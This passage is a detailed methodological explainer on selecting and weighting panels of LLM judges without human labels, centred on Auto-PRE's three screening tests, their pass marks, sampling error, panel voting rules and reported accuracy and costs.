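The most serious gap in the pertinence test is that the wrong choice is always irrelevant to the question. A judge that only checks whether an answer is on topic could score 1.00. If the question were when the Berlin Wall fell, this judge would reject an elegant passage about the Great Wall of China, but it might still prefer a well-written answer that gives 1991 to a plain one that gives 1989.

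Errors of this kind are common. In *SLMJury* (2026), small language models marked solutions as correct or incorrect, and 60% to 65% of the three best judges' errors were wrong answers marked correct. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes models taking the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. The LLM that graded the exam gave too much credit for style and length, and sometimes rated answers with fatal legal errors as close to passing.

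Fluent reasoning can make a wrong answer more convincing. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that weak judges were especially easy to mislead this way. When the researchers interrupted the reasoning with true statements, almost every judge became less willing to accept the answers. The interruptions added no false information, so the text's smooth flow must have been part of what persuaded the judges.

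Detail can also mislead a judge. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tests judges that compare answers about images and finds that they often prefer the more informative answer to the correct one. In the original benchmark, the more informative answer was misleading in 32% of the pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised the share of misleading pairs to half, accuracy fell to just above chance. A judge that favors detail can therefore seem competent on a dataset where the more informative answer is usually correct.

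An answer can also mislead while keeping its main point. *FACTWASH* (2026) studies AI systems that store notes for later use and sometimes record hearsay as fact. For example, "Tom heard that the office is closing" might become "The office is closing". An LLM judge missed 14 of the 20 notes from a real system that a person had marked as misleading. In its explanations, the judge often wrote that the note had kept the core fact. Replacing Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 5 reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The study used only one prompt, so a better one might help.

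An evaluator can add pairs that test whether a judge notices errors, without collecting labels on the answers to be judged. One way is to take a correct answer, change a fact or a reasoning step, and pair the two versions. The judge should prefer the original, provided it was right and the change matters. But obvious errors may now be too easy to catch. In a test of this kind in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, the 2026 judges overlooked broken reasoning in only 2 to 10 of 100 pairs, after allowing for chance, compared with 35 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Subtle errors separate judges better, as the wide range of scores on JudgeBench shows, but creating them reliably requires questions with verifiable answers.

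### Making the test harder for current models

GPT-3.5-turbo already scored 1.00 on the easiest version of the test, so current models would probably all score close to 1.00. To keep the test useful, an evaluator needs irrelevant answers that are harder to recognise.

The simplest change keeps the topic but alters a small, decisive part of the question. In one LLMBar pair, the question is what "smaller fish to fry" means, and the irrelevant answer explains the much more common phrase "bigger fish to fry". A judge that reads carelessly will prefer the familiar explanation. In another pair, the question is what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The relevant answer says only that there was an independence referendum, while the other describes the region's location, culture and independence movement at length but never mentions the vote.

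A judge can be even more likely to overrate an irrelevant answer if it shares words with the question. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* inserts sentences based on a search query into passages that aren't relevant to it. An evaluator could do the same with answers, as long as the new sentences don't supply the missing information. Length can also help hide the problem, as it did in the 12,000-token response about electric fields that Qwen3-Max overrated.

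Asking a model to write a convincing but useless answer is less dependable. When Zeng and colleagues tried this with GPT-4, most of the answers were either correct or obviously bad. For example, when asked to explain why 4/16 equals 1/4, GPT-4 wrote that the number 4 was playing hide and seek in the fraction. Newer models may do this better, but then someone must check that their answers are useless.

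Some harder pairs need no such check because a program can determine which answer is right, so the evaluator can produce as many as necessary. Zeng and colleagues tried instructions that required particular combinations of words, and addition in base 9, where 5 + 5 is 11. These pairs remained challenging for GPT-4 even with the team's best prompts. The tasks are artificial, though, and success on them may not carry over to judging summaries or conversation.

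Filtering out easy pairs works for any of these methods, but the choice of filter affects the result. If one of the candidates does the filtering, the test keeps the pairs that candidate gets wrong, which makes the candidate's score unfairly low. Using judges from outside the candidate pool avoids this, though candidates from the same model families as those judges may still be at a disadvantage. Filtering also raises the share of faulty pairs, because a pair whose expected verdict is wrong looks like one that fools every judge. If 5 of 100 pairs are faulty and the filter keeps those 5 along with 15 that are truly difficult, a quarter of the remaining pairs are faulty. A person should therefore read the remaining pairs, which takes far less time than labelling a dataset.

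## Turning test scores into a choice of judges

The three tests give each candidate judge two proportions, Pc and Pp, and a pass or fail, Ps. To choose a panel from these results, an evaluator needs a pass mark for each proportion, a rule for combining the tests, and a weight for each remaining judge.

### Auto-PRE's rules

Auto-PRE keeps a judge only if it passes all three tests. It then weights the judge's votes by the average of its scores:

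weight = (Pc + Pp + Ps) ÷ 3

A judge must pass all three tests, so a high score on one can't make up for failing another. On open-ended questions, three of Chen and colleagues' seven candidates passed the consistency test and four passed each of the other tests, but only GPT-4 and ChatGLM-Pro passed all three. This rule guards against choosing a judge because of a lucky pass. ChatGLM3-6B, for example, passed one test on each of two datasets but never reached a final panel.

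The rule also rejects a judge that fails any one test, even the least reliable one. If a good judge has a 90% chance of passing each test, and the results are independent, it has only a 73% chance of passing all three. The rule excluded GPT-3.5-turbo from judging open-ended questions only because it failed the confidence test, by margins small enough to be due to chance.

In the preprint, Chen and colleagues used fixed pass marks of 0.55 for consistency, which they took from PRE, and 0.7 for pertinence, which they based on their own candidates' scores. A mark of 0.55 is lenient, because a judge that chooses at random has about a 14% chance of exceeding it on 100 pairs and about a 2% chance on 400.

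The published version replaces both fixed pass marks with the candidates' mean score, so whether a judge passes depends on which other models are tested. The table shows the effect on four invented pools of candidates.

| Pc scores in the pool | Pass mark (mean) | Scores that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94 | 0.955 | 0.97, 0.96 |
| 0.56, 0.52, 0.48, 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.56, 0.52 |
| 0.90, 0.84, 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
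| 0.90, 0.84, 0.81, 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.90, 0.84, 0.81 |

At least one judge always fails, because the scores can't all exceed their own mean. If the scores are all equal, every judge fails. In the first pool, two excellent judges therefore fail over differences that are probably noise. In the second, two judges pass even though they are close to guessing. In the last pool, adding one very weak candidate lowers the mean enough for two more judges to pass.

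The reported panels may not follow the published rule, which requires a score above the mean. ChatGLM3-6B and FastChat-t5-3b both passed the pertinence test on news summaries. FastChat-t5-3b scored too low with unrelated reports to have passed those versions of the test, which rules them out. With rewritten reports, ChatGLM3-6B never scores above 0.77 in the preprint. That score would exceed the mean only if GPT-4 and Vicuna-7b, for which the preprint gives no scores, averaged below 0.6. The fixed mark of 0.7 fits the result much better.

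### A worked example

This example uses invented scores for five candidates.

| Candidate | Pc | Pp | Ps | Mean as pass mark | Fixed pass marks | Weight if kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 | Keep | Keep | 0.95 |
| B | 0.84 | 0.80 | 1 | Keep | Keep | 0.88 |
| C | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0 | Reject | Reject | – |
| D | 0.70 | 0.76 | 1 | Reject | Keep | 0.82 |
| E | 0.48 | 0.49 | 1 | Reject | Reject | – |

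The mean scores are 0.74 for consistency and 0.78 for pertinence. Judges A and B score above both means. C does too but fails the confidence test, and D scores just below both. A's weight is (0.90 + 0.95 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.95, and B's is 0.88.

Suppose A prefers the first answer in a pair, while B and D prefer the second. The panel of A and B chooses the first answer by 0.95 to 0.88. With fixed pass marks of 0.55 and 0.7, D joins the panel with a weight of 0.82, and the second answer wins by 1.70 to 0.95. The choice of pass marks reversed the result even though every judge's verdict stayed the same.

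The mean rule also makes B's place depend on E, the worst candidate. Without E, the pass marks would rise to about 0.81 and 0.85, B would fail on pertinence, and only A would be left.

### How much the weights matter

Every judge that Auto-PRE keeps has a Ps of 1, so Ps adds a third of a point to every weight. This doesn't change which judge has the most weight, but it makes the relative differences between weights smaller. In the example, A's weight is 8% higher than B's, but it would be 13% higher if the weights were based on Pc and Pp alone.

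With the fixed marks, every judge on the panel has a weight above (0.55 + 0.7 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.75, and none has a weight above 1. Any four judges therefore outweigh any three. If each judge casts one vote per pair, the weights cannot overturn a majority in a panel of three, five or seven. In panels of two, four or six, the weights only break ties.

In a panel of two, the judge with more weight wins every disagreement, so the other judge has no effect. This may explain why the panel of GPT-4 and ChatGLM-Pro was as accurate on open-ended questions as GPT-4 alone (both 78.2%). The weights have more influence when judges give scores and the panel averages them.

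If judges err independently, the weights that minimise errors differ much more from judge to judge. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the same formula that PRE uses to turn a judge's accuracy into a weight. The formula gives a judge that is right 90% of the time 5.4 times the weight of one that is right 60% of the time. An evaluator can't put Pc or Pp directly into it, because neither is an accuracy.

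Even accurate weights help little when judges make the same mistakes. Kohli weighted nine judges by their measured accuracy, which raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2% on one dataset and left it unchanged on three others. Evaluators can also estimate weights from the judges' agreement with each other. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), these weights beat equal votes in simulations with independent judges of unequal quality.

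### Sampling error

Pc and Pp are estimates from a sample of *m* items. Their standard error is:

standard error = √(score × (1 − score) ÷ *m*)

If a judge scores 0.80 on 100 items, the standard error is 0.04, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.88. Halving the standard error requires four times as many items. If the pass mark is 0.78, a judge whose true score is 0.80 will fail about 31% of the time with 100 items and 16% of the time with 400.

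The formula doesn't work for scores close to 1. It gives a judge that gets all 100 items right a standard error of zero, as if the score were certain. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* uses the Wilson interval, which would give this judge a more sensible range of 0.96 to 1.

Pairing seven models' answers to each of 100 questions gives 2,100 pairs, but not 2,100 independent tests, because pairs that share a question tend to be easy or hard together. An evaluator can allow for this by resampling whole questions instead of single pairs when estimating the error. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing model evaluations, does this automatically.

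An evaluator can account for sampling error by requiring the lower end of the confidence interval for a judge's score to exceed the pass mark. With a pass mark of 0.7 and 100 items, a judge that scores 0.80 would pass and one that scores 0.76 would not.

### How many items separate two candidates

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of items needed to compare two models. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap at the usual 5% significance level, it is:

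*N* = 7.85 × *V* ÷ (*a* − *b*)²

*V* = *a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*) − 2*r*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

Here *a* and *b* are the two true scores, and *r* is the correlation between the two models' results on the same items. In Kotawala's example, the scores are 0.65 and 0.60, *r* is 0.3, and the formula gives 1,028 items. The next table applies the formula to candidate judges, assuming a correlation of 0.5 when they judge the same items and 0 when they judge different ones.

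| True scores | Items per judge, different items | Items, same for both judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.70 | 290 | 150 |
| 0.80 and 0.75 | 1,090 | 550 |
| 0.80 and 0.78 | 6,500 | 3,300 |

Using the same items helps because an unusually hard sample lowers both scores, so it affects the gap less. For 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that treating the two sets of results as independent typically required 2.15 times as many items as comparing them item by item. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends item-by-item comparison in general, since it adds precision with no downside.

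The analysis must also account for the judges being tested on the same items. Suppose two judges take the consistency test on the same 100 pairs. Both are consistent on 70 pairs, only the first on 15, only the second on 5 and neither on 10, so their scores are 0.85 and 0.75. If the two sets of results were treated as independent samples, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. McNemar's test uses only the 20 pairs where the judges differ, and a split at least as uneven as 15–5 would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

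Standard calculators can underestimate the number of items needed. In Kotawala's example, three of the five tools he compared give 515 items instead of 1,028 if the user applies the usual correction for correlation to their output. Comparing many candidates requires more items, because each comparison is another chance of finding a false difference. Five candidates make ten comparisons, and the simplest correction for this increases the number of items by about 70%.

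*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new evaluation. These tests need no human labels, so running that many is often feasible. But it is rarely worth running 3,300 items to distinguish a score of 0.80 from 0.78, because such a small gap is weak evidence of which judge is more accurate. It is more sensible to treat the two judges as equal and choose on cost or model family.

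### One judge or a panel

The value of a larger panel depends on how often its members make the same mistakes. Kohli converts the number of judges, *k*, and the average correlation between their errors, *r*, into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39 on the main dataset, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Five judges are equivalent to about 2.0, and at that correlation no panel can exceed 2.6. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used the same three collections of language-inference questions and found that 32 judges were equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.2 independent votes.

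Adding a judge can make a panel less accurate. When Kohli removed each of nine judges in turn, the panel's accuracy improved in six cases, including by 1.3 points without Gemini 2.5 Pro. Running one judge several times also adds little. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, a small Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five.

A panel with few effective votes can still be at least as good as its best member. *SynthAVE* (2026) combined 21 judge set-ups, made from several model families and prompts, to label products in online shops. The set-ups were worth only about 2.6 effective votes, but the panel outperformed each of them. In *SLMJury*, all ten panels drawn from the five best judges scored between 88.8% and 89.6%, close to the best single judge's 89.55%.

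An evaluator without human labels doesn't know which judge is best, so a small panel is usually safer than a single judge. Three or five judges provide most of the benefit, and an odd number avoids most ties. Li, Yu and Li found ties on at most 1.3% of items with five or seven judges, but on 2.1% to 12.3% with four or eight.

Choosing judges from different model families should reduce shared errors, but it doesn't guarantee independence. In *SynthAVE*, the average error correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. In Kohli's study the difference was much smaller, and the two judges with the most similar errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families.

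The most accurate judges don't necessarily make the best panel, because their errors may overlap. Li, Yu and Li checked every panel of five and seven judges on four datasets. In all eight cases, replacing one or two of the most accurate judges improved both the panel's accuracy and the diversity of its errors. Accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 1.1 points when they chose the replacements for diversity, and some of that gain may be luck, because the search compared thousands of panels.

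Finding such replacements requires labels. In *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) use a small labelled set to drop judges that duplicate others, add judges that improve the panel, and stop when the gain becomes too small. Auto-PRE tests each judge separately, so it can fill a panel with judges that all make the same errors.

### Choosing a voting rule

A majority vote treats both kinds of error alike, which is reasonable when a panel compares two answers. When the panel decides whether to accept an answer, a wrong acceptance may do much more harm than a wrong rejection. Requiring a unanimous vote to accept reduces wrong acceptances, but each extra judge makes the panel more likely to reject a correct answer.

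*Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) tested this rule on database queries. Six open-weight models each wrote one query for each of 82 requests, and the same models then judged all 492. A query counted as correct if it returned the right results on ten test databases. The researchers tried all 63 possible panels of one to six judges, and a panel accepted a query only if every member approved it.

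Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best panels of two or three accepted slightly fewer wrong queries and still accepted almost all the correct ones. Panels of four or five accepted few wrong queries but rejected more correct ones. The panels that did best often included the two strongest models.

The study had few wrong queries on which to measure wrong acceptances, because most of the six models answered almost every request correctly. Ullah and Serwadda also didn't test majority voting, so the study doesn't show how much unanimity improves on it. They recommend testing a panel on the output of the model it will check, because a panel could do well with one model's queries and badly with another's.

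Unanimous panels can still be wrong. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%.

A compromise is to give each judge a veto only over serious errors. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) used the majority label from three judges of legal answers, unless any one of them gave a "red" label, which overrode the others. This worked best of the four methods tried.

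### Before the exam: the dataset and the prompt

Other results support Auto-PRE's practice of repeating the exam for each dataset. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, a different judge was the most accurate on each of three pairwise datasets. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) found that every judge it examined became less reliable at checking answers against source documents as the answers grew longer. If a dataset mixes very short and very long answers, it may be worth testing judges on each group separately.

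The evaluator should fix the prompt, temperature and answer format before the exam, because trying several prompts and keeping whichever one lets a judge pass makes a lucky pass more likely. A judge with a 50% chance of passing the confidence test by luck has a 75% chance of passing at least once with two prompts, if the results are independent. The evaluator can compare prompts on one set of items and run the exam on another.

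### After a model update

A new version of a judge needs to be tested again, even if it has the same name and size. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), Zhang and Yang studied three upgrades using proposals for machine learning research. Qwen 3.6 scored the proposals more generously than Qwen 3.5. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 with weak proposals but more generous with strong ones. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific explanation for each.

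A repetition test would not have revealed Mistral's problem. The problem also depended on the material and the prompt. The same version could still distinguish good code reviews from bad ones, and rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of its scores for proposals.

Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 model calls, in this order:

1. **Has the judge stopped distinguishing between items?** If more than half the scores are identical, or known good and bad items get similar scores, don't use the new version.
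2. **Has the ranking changed?** If the two versions agree less with each other than each does with itself on a second run, rescore everything with the new version or keep the old one.
3. **Has only the level of the scores changed?** If more than 10% of items move across the pass line, adjust the new scores to match the old scale.

The researchers set these thresholds after seeing some of their results, so the exact numbers are provisional. A small check can also underestimate a change. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, 12.5% of the 48 test items crossed the cutoff, compared with 33% in a larger set. Comparing good and bad items requires some labels, but checking for identical scores and changed rankings does not.

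### When nobody passes

The all-three rule can leave no judges on the panel, for example if the most consistent judges all fail on pertinence. The evaluator should first check for faults in the exam, such as unreadable replies, supposedly irrelevant answers that do answer the question, or an easy set that is too hard. If some candidates failed by less than the sampling error, running more items may show whether they pass.

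If the failures are real, whether to keep a judge depends on which test it failed and by how much. A judge with a Pc below 0.55 can't be right more than 77.5% of the time, however well it does on the other tests, so it isn't worth keeping with that prompt. A judge that narrowly fails only the confidence test may still be usable if its stated confidence won't be used.

If no candidate passes, the evaluator can try stronger candidates or a new prompt, with fresh test items. Lowering the pass marks until a judge passes would defeat the purpose of the tests. If the new attempts also fail, people should make the final decisions, at least for the comparisons that matter most.

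## How well the three tests together chose judges

Chen and colleagues tried Auto-PRE on three tasks and compared its panels' verdicts with human labels. On each task, the tests selected the most accurate candidates. The resulting panels agreed with people slightly more often than panels chosen by a single test or by the human-marked exam, and about as often as GPT-4 alone. But part of the reported gain seems to come from the weighting of votes rather than the choice of judges. Nearly all the candidates are also models from 2023.

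### The experiment

The three tasks were summarising news reports, answering open-ended questions and continuing everyday conversations, with 100 items each. Seven models answered every item, giving 21 pairs of answers per item and 2,100 per task. Seven candidate judges compared the answers in each pair, in both orders, and scored each answer alone. Chen and colleagues used human labels only to run the human-marked exam for comparison and to measure accuracy at the end.

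The labels for news and open-ended questions came from PRE. Five crowd workers rated each answer from 1 to 5, and workers then directly compared any two answers with tied ratings. Chu and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Even after they dropped the highest and lowest label for each item, alpha was only 0.46 for the ratings and 0.30 for the direct comparisons. Annotators agreed much more about conversation, where three people rated each reply and Chen and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.86.

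Three of the candidates (GPT-3.5-turbo, FastChat-t5-3b and Vicuna-7b) had also written some of the news summaries and answers, and a fourth, ChatGLM3-6B, is a newer version of a model that had. Self-preference could therefore affect any panel that includes them. The human-marked exam had a small advantage on the same two tasks because it tested candidates on comparisons between three of the seven answering models, and those comparisons also appear to count towards the final accuracy figures.

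### Accuracy of the panels

The table shows pairwise accuracy in the published version. The differences are small enough to need two decimal places.

| Method | News summaries | Open-ended questions | Everyday conversation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 73.69% | 78.15% | 80.88% | 77.57% |
| All seven judges, unscreened | 74.01% | 75.42% | 74.13% | 74.52% |
| Consistency test only | 73.81% | 76.64% | 80.48% | 76.98% |
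| Confidence test only | 73.98% | 76.58% | 79.00% | 76.52% |
| Pertinence test only | 73.79% | 77.02% | 80.65% | 77.15% |
| Human-marked exam | 74.23% | 78.01% | 80.85% | 77.70% |
| All three tests | 74.62% | 78.21% | 81.61% | 78.15% |

Most of the benefit of screening came on conversation, where any one of the tests raised the panel's accuracy by 5 to 7 points. Using all three tests instead of one added 1.0 to 1.6 points on average. The panel's gain over GPT-4 alone averaged 0.6 points, and on open-ended questions it was about one more correct comparison in 2,100.

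In the preprint by Chen and colleagues, Auto-PRE's advantage over GPT-4 was statistically significant in all six comparisons where judges scored answers individually, but in none of the three pairwise comparisons. The published version instead reports significance tests against the panel chosen by the consistency test alone. All three pairwise gains over that panel are significant at the 1% level.

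Panels did better against GPT-4 when the judges gave scores. Averaged across the three tasks and two scales (1 to 5 and 0 to 100), Auto-PRE's panel beat GPT-4 by 4.5 points and the unscreened panel beat it by 2.7, so pooling the scores accounts for more of the gain than screening and weighting do.

The preprint's figures for Auto-PRE are lower than the revised version's in four of the nine comparisons and identical in the other five. For pairwise judging of news summaries, the preprint gives 74.12%, slightly below the human-marked exam's 74.23%, so the claim that Auto-PRE beats that exam everywhere depends on the revised figures. The two versions use different pass marks, which may explain the change. The preprint also lists GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on conversation as 80.61%, while the revised version lists 68.12%. GPT-3.5-turbo is among the three best judges on that task with either figure.

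### Which judges passed

The next table lists the candidates roughly from most to least accurate and shows which tests each one passed.

| Candidate | News summaries | Open-ended questions | Everyday conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | All three | All three | All three |
| ChatGLM-Pro | All three | All three | All three |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | All three | Consistency, pertinence | All three |
| FastChat-t5-3b | All three | Pertinence, confidence | Consistency, pertinence |
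| Baichuan2-13b | Confidence | Confidence | Pertinence |
| ChatGLM3-6B | Pertinence | None | Confidence |
| Vicuna-7b | None | None | None |

On every task, the judges that passed all three tests were the most accurate of the seven. They were the top four on news, the top two on open-ended questions and the top three on conversation. Someone picking four of the seven at random would have a 1 in 35 chance of getting the top four. The three successes aren't independent, though, because the same seven models were tested each time and their ability varied widely.

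The human-marked exam made mistakes too. On the conversation task, it rejected FastChat-t5-3b and Baichuan2-13b, although their accuracy on the whole task was 66.1% and 62.6%, above PRE's 60% pass mark. This was probably because an exam covers only a sample of the comparisons.

The table only partly supports Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the three tests complement each other. Dropping the pertinence test would have left all three final panels unchanged, because every judge that failed it also failed another test. Dropping the consistency test would have changed only one panel, adding FastChat-t5-3b to the judges of open-ended questions. The confidence test made the most difference. It alone excluded GPT-3.5-turbo from judging open-ended questions, by a margin that could be due to chance, and FastChat-t5-3b from judging conversation.

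For these seven candidates, requiring a judge to pass only two of the three tests would have worked almost as well. The panel for all three tasks would have been GPT-4, ChatGLM-Pro, GPT-3.5-turbo and FastChat-t5-3b, which were the four most accurate judges each time. With equal votes, this panel scored 73.81% on news, 77.02% on open-ended questions and 80.48% on conversation. That is about a point below Auto-PRE's results, and part of the gap may be due to the equal votes.

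### The same judges with different results

In four cases, two methods selected exactly the same judges but reported different accuracy. The choice of judges can't explain these gaps.

| Task | Judges on both panels | Lower result | Higher result |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | GPT-4, ChatGLM-Pro, GPT-3.5-turbo, FastChat-t5-3b | Consistency test, equal votes: 73.81% | All three tests, weighted votes: 74.62% |
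| News summaries | The same four and Baichuan2-13b | Confidence test, equal votes: 73.98% | Human-marked exam, weighted votes: 74.23% |
| Open-ended questions | GPT-4, ChatGLM-Pro, GPT-3.5-turbo, FastChat-t5-3b | Pertinence test, equal votes: 77.02% | Human-marked exam, weighted votes: 78.01% |
| Everyday conversation | GPT-4, ChatGLM-Pro, GPT-3.5-turbo | Human-marked exam, weighted votes: 80.85% | All three tests, weighted votes: 81.61% |

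The weights probably explain the full exam's advantage. The preprint specifies equal votes for the single-test panels, and in the three cases that compare equal with weighted votes, the weighted panel did better by 0.25 to 0.99 points. On news, the other two tests removed no judge that the consistency test had kept, so selection explains none of the full exam's 0.81-point advantage there. To show what the extra tests contribute to selection, Chen and colleagues would need to give all the panels the same kind of weights.

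Weights can easily have an effect of this size in a panel of four, because they can break two-against-two ties. If 10% of comparisons tie without weights and a tie counts as half right, weights that favour the right side in 58% of those ties would add 0.8 points.

The gap on conversation is harder to explain. Auto-PRE's weights are too similar for one judge to outvote two, so in a panel of three the weights should matter only if one judge's vote doesn't count. This could happen because Chen and colleagues average the results over both orders. If they average each judge's two verdicts before the vote, a judge whose verdict changes with the order counts as neutral. If the other two then disagree, the one with the larger weight wins.

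The result for the panel of GPT-4 and ChatGLM-Pro on open-ended questions fits this explanation. The panel's reported accuracy is 78.21%. If the same judge's verdict had decided every disagreement, the panel's accuracy would have equalled that judge's own, either 78.15% or 70.42%.

Some of the gaps may also be unrelated to the weights. The confidence test kept the same four judges on open-ended questions in both versions of the paper, but their panel scored 75.98% in the preprint and 76.58% in the published table. Chen and colleagues don't explain the change. Differences of about half a point between methods are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

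### Choosing judges by reputation

Neither version compares Auto-PRE with the simplest way of choosing judges without labels, which is to take the models with the best general record. In 2023, that would have meant GPT-4, and using it alone would have lowered pairwise accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.9 points.

An evaluator might have chosen the three commercial candidates as a panel: GPT-4, ChatGLM-Pro and GPT-3.5-turbo. Three of the reported panels consist of these models. On conversation, Auto-PRE and the human-marked exam both selected them, and the panels scored 81.61% and 80.85% respectively. On open-ended questions, the consistency test selected them, and the panel scored 76.64%, 1.6 points below Auto-PRE. There is no reported result for this panel on news.

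PRE's data allow a broader check. Chu and colleagues list Chatbot Arena ranks for nine of their eleven judges, although two of those ranks belong to larger versions of the models. The Spearman correlation between these ranks and the judges' pairwise accuracy is 0.42 on news summaries and 0.62 on open-ended questions. Most of the mismatch comes from FastChat-t5-3b, which ranked 25th of 28 on the leaderboard but was the third-best judge of news summaries. Without it, the correlations rise to 0.83 and 0.95.

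So a leaderboard would have been a good guide to every judge but one. Vicuna-7b ranked 14th, well above FastChat-t5-3b, but it judged news summaries no better than chance. Auto-PRE rejected Vicuna-7b for that task and kept FastChat-t5-3b. Although it is only one case, it is the experiment's clearest example of the tests finding something that a model's reputation would not have shown.

### Preference for GPT answers

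A panel that is no more accurate than GPT-4 could still be worth using if it is fairer to other model families. To test whether it was fairer, Chen and colleagues looked at the pairs comparing GPT-3.5-turbo with ChatGLM2-6B, 100 on news and 100 on open-ended questions.

The measure differs between the preprint and the published version. The published version measures undeserved wins. It takes the cases in which people preferred ChatGLM2-6B or saw a tie, and gives the share in which the method still chose GPT-3.5-turbo. The preprint measures excess wins, or how much more often the method chose GPT-3.5-turbo than people did. If people chose it 45 times and the method chose it 90 times, the excess is 100%.

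| Method | Undeserved wins, news | Excess wins, news | Undeserved wins, questions | Excess wins, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 83.6% | +84.4% | 87.9% | +41.0% |
| All seven judges, unscreened | 68.2% | +34.6% | 84.9% | −0.6% |
| Human-marked exam | 77.3% | +42.7% | 71.2% | +17.4% |
| All three tests | 65.5% | +52.2% | 74.2% | +32.8% |

Auto-PRE favoured GPT-3.5-turbo less than GPT-4 did on both measures. Whether screening helped is less clear. In the published version, Auto-PRE's panel gave fewer undeserved wins than the unscreened panel on both tasks. In the preprint, the unscreened panel favoured GPT-3.5-turbo less than Auto-PRE's did on both tasks, and on open-ended questions it chose that model about as often as people did.

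This may be because screening raised the GPT family's share of the votes. Two of the seven candidates are GPT models, but so were two of the four judges on the news panel and one of the two on open-ended questions. Weak judges can also make a panel look fairer without being fair themselves, because random votes pull the panel's preferences towards an even split.

But the preprint and the published version give figures for the unscreened panel that are hard to reconcile. The percentages for open-ended questions fit a total of 200 verdicts, with each pair counted once in each order. People preferred GPT-3.5-turbo in 134 of these and ChatGLM2-6B in 18, and saw a tie in 48. According to the published version, the unscreened panel agreed with people on 130 of the 152 verdicts where they had a preference, and chose GPT-3.5-turbo in 56 of the 66 cases where people hadn't. So at most 10 of the 130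 agreements were for ChatGLM2-6B, and at least 120 were for GPT-3.5-turbo. Adding the other 56 gives GPT-3.5-turbo at least 176 wins, 31% more than people gave it, while the preprint reports 0.6% fewer. The two versions may have treated ties within the panel differently. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the preprint's figures are poor evidence that screening made the bias worse.

The two versions are fully consistent for GPT-4 and Auto-PRE. On open-ended questions, people preferred ChatGLM2-6B in 18 verdicts, and GPT-4 agreed with none of them and Auto-PRE with 5. On news, people preferred ChatGLM2-6B in 74 verdicts, and GPT-4 agreed with 14 of them and Auto-PRE with 31. Auto-PRE did better than GPT-4, but it still missed most of the verdicts in which people preferred ChatGLM2-6B to the GPT model.

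The experiment also can't show that judges' bias toward their own model family caused the errors. GPT-3.5-turbo may write in a style that judges from every family overrate. Separating the two explanations would require the non-GPT judges' results on the same pairs, but Chen and colleagues report results only for GPT-4 and the combined methods.

### Costs

The automatic exam costs less than $1, compared with about $115 for the human-marked one. Chen and colleagues also compare the cost of judging with several panels, treating open-source models as free. The last column applies their prices to one task of 4,200 comparisons, or about 4.2 million tokens.

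| Judges | Price per million tokens | Cost of one task |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source models and ChatGLM-Pro | $1 | $4 |
| Open-source models, with ChatGLM-Pro and GPT-3.5-turbo each run with two prompts | $4 | $17 |
| GPT-4 alone | $40 | $168 |
| Open-source models, ChatGLM-Pro, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 | $42 | $176 |

A panel that includes GPT-4 thus costs slightly more than GPT-4 alone. Chen and colleagues say that Auto-PRE can cut the cost by 90% with almost no loss of accuracy. They report a loss of 3% in the preprint and 0.54% in the published version. The 90% saving matches the $4 panel without GPT-4.

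Results from PRE suggest that the loss depends on the task. Without GPT-4, Chu and colleagues' panel was 0.4 points less accurate than GPT-4 alone on news summaries but 4.1 points less accurate on open-ended questions. The saving also comes from using cheaper judges, which an evaluator could do with any selection method. The automatic exam itself saves the cost of human labels.

Prices have since fallen so far that leaving out the strongest judge saves little. *Reliability without Validity*, a 2026 study of 21 judges, lists GPT-5.4 at $2.50 per million input tokens in April 2026. At that price, reading all 4,200 comparisons would cost about $10.50. Human labels are now the larger expense, so choosing judges without them is more attractive than it was in 2023.

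### Evidence on newer judges

Chen and colleagues name three limits of their work in the preprint. Because of cost, they tested only a small number of candidates and left out models such as Claude 2 and Llama-2-70b. Some results, particularly the effects of different prompts, need more investigation. The experiments also cover only three tasks, none of which involves long documents or answers that draw on retrieved sources.

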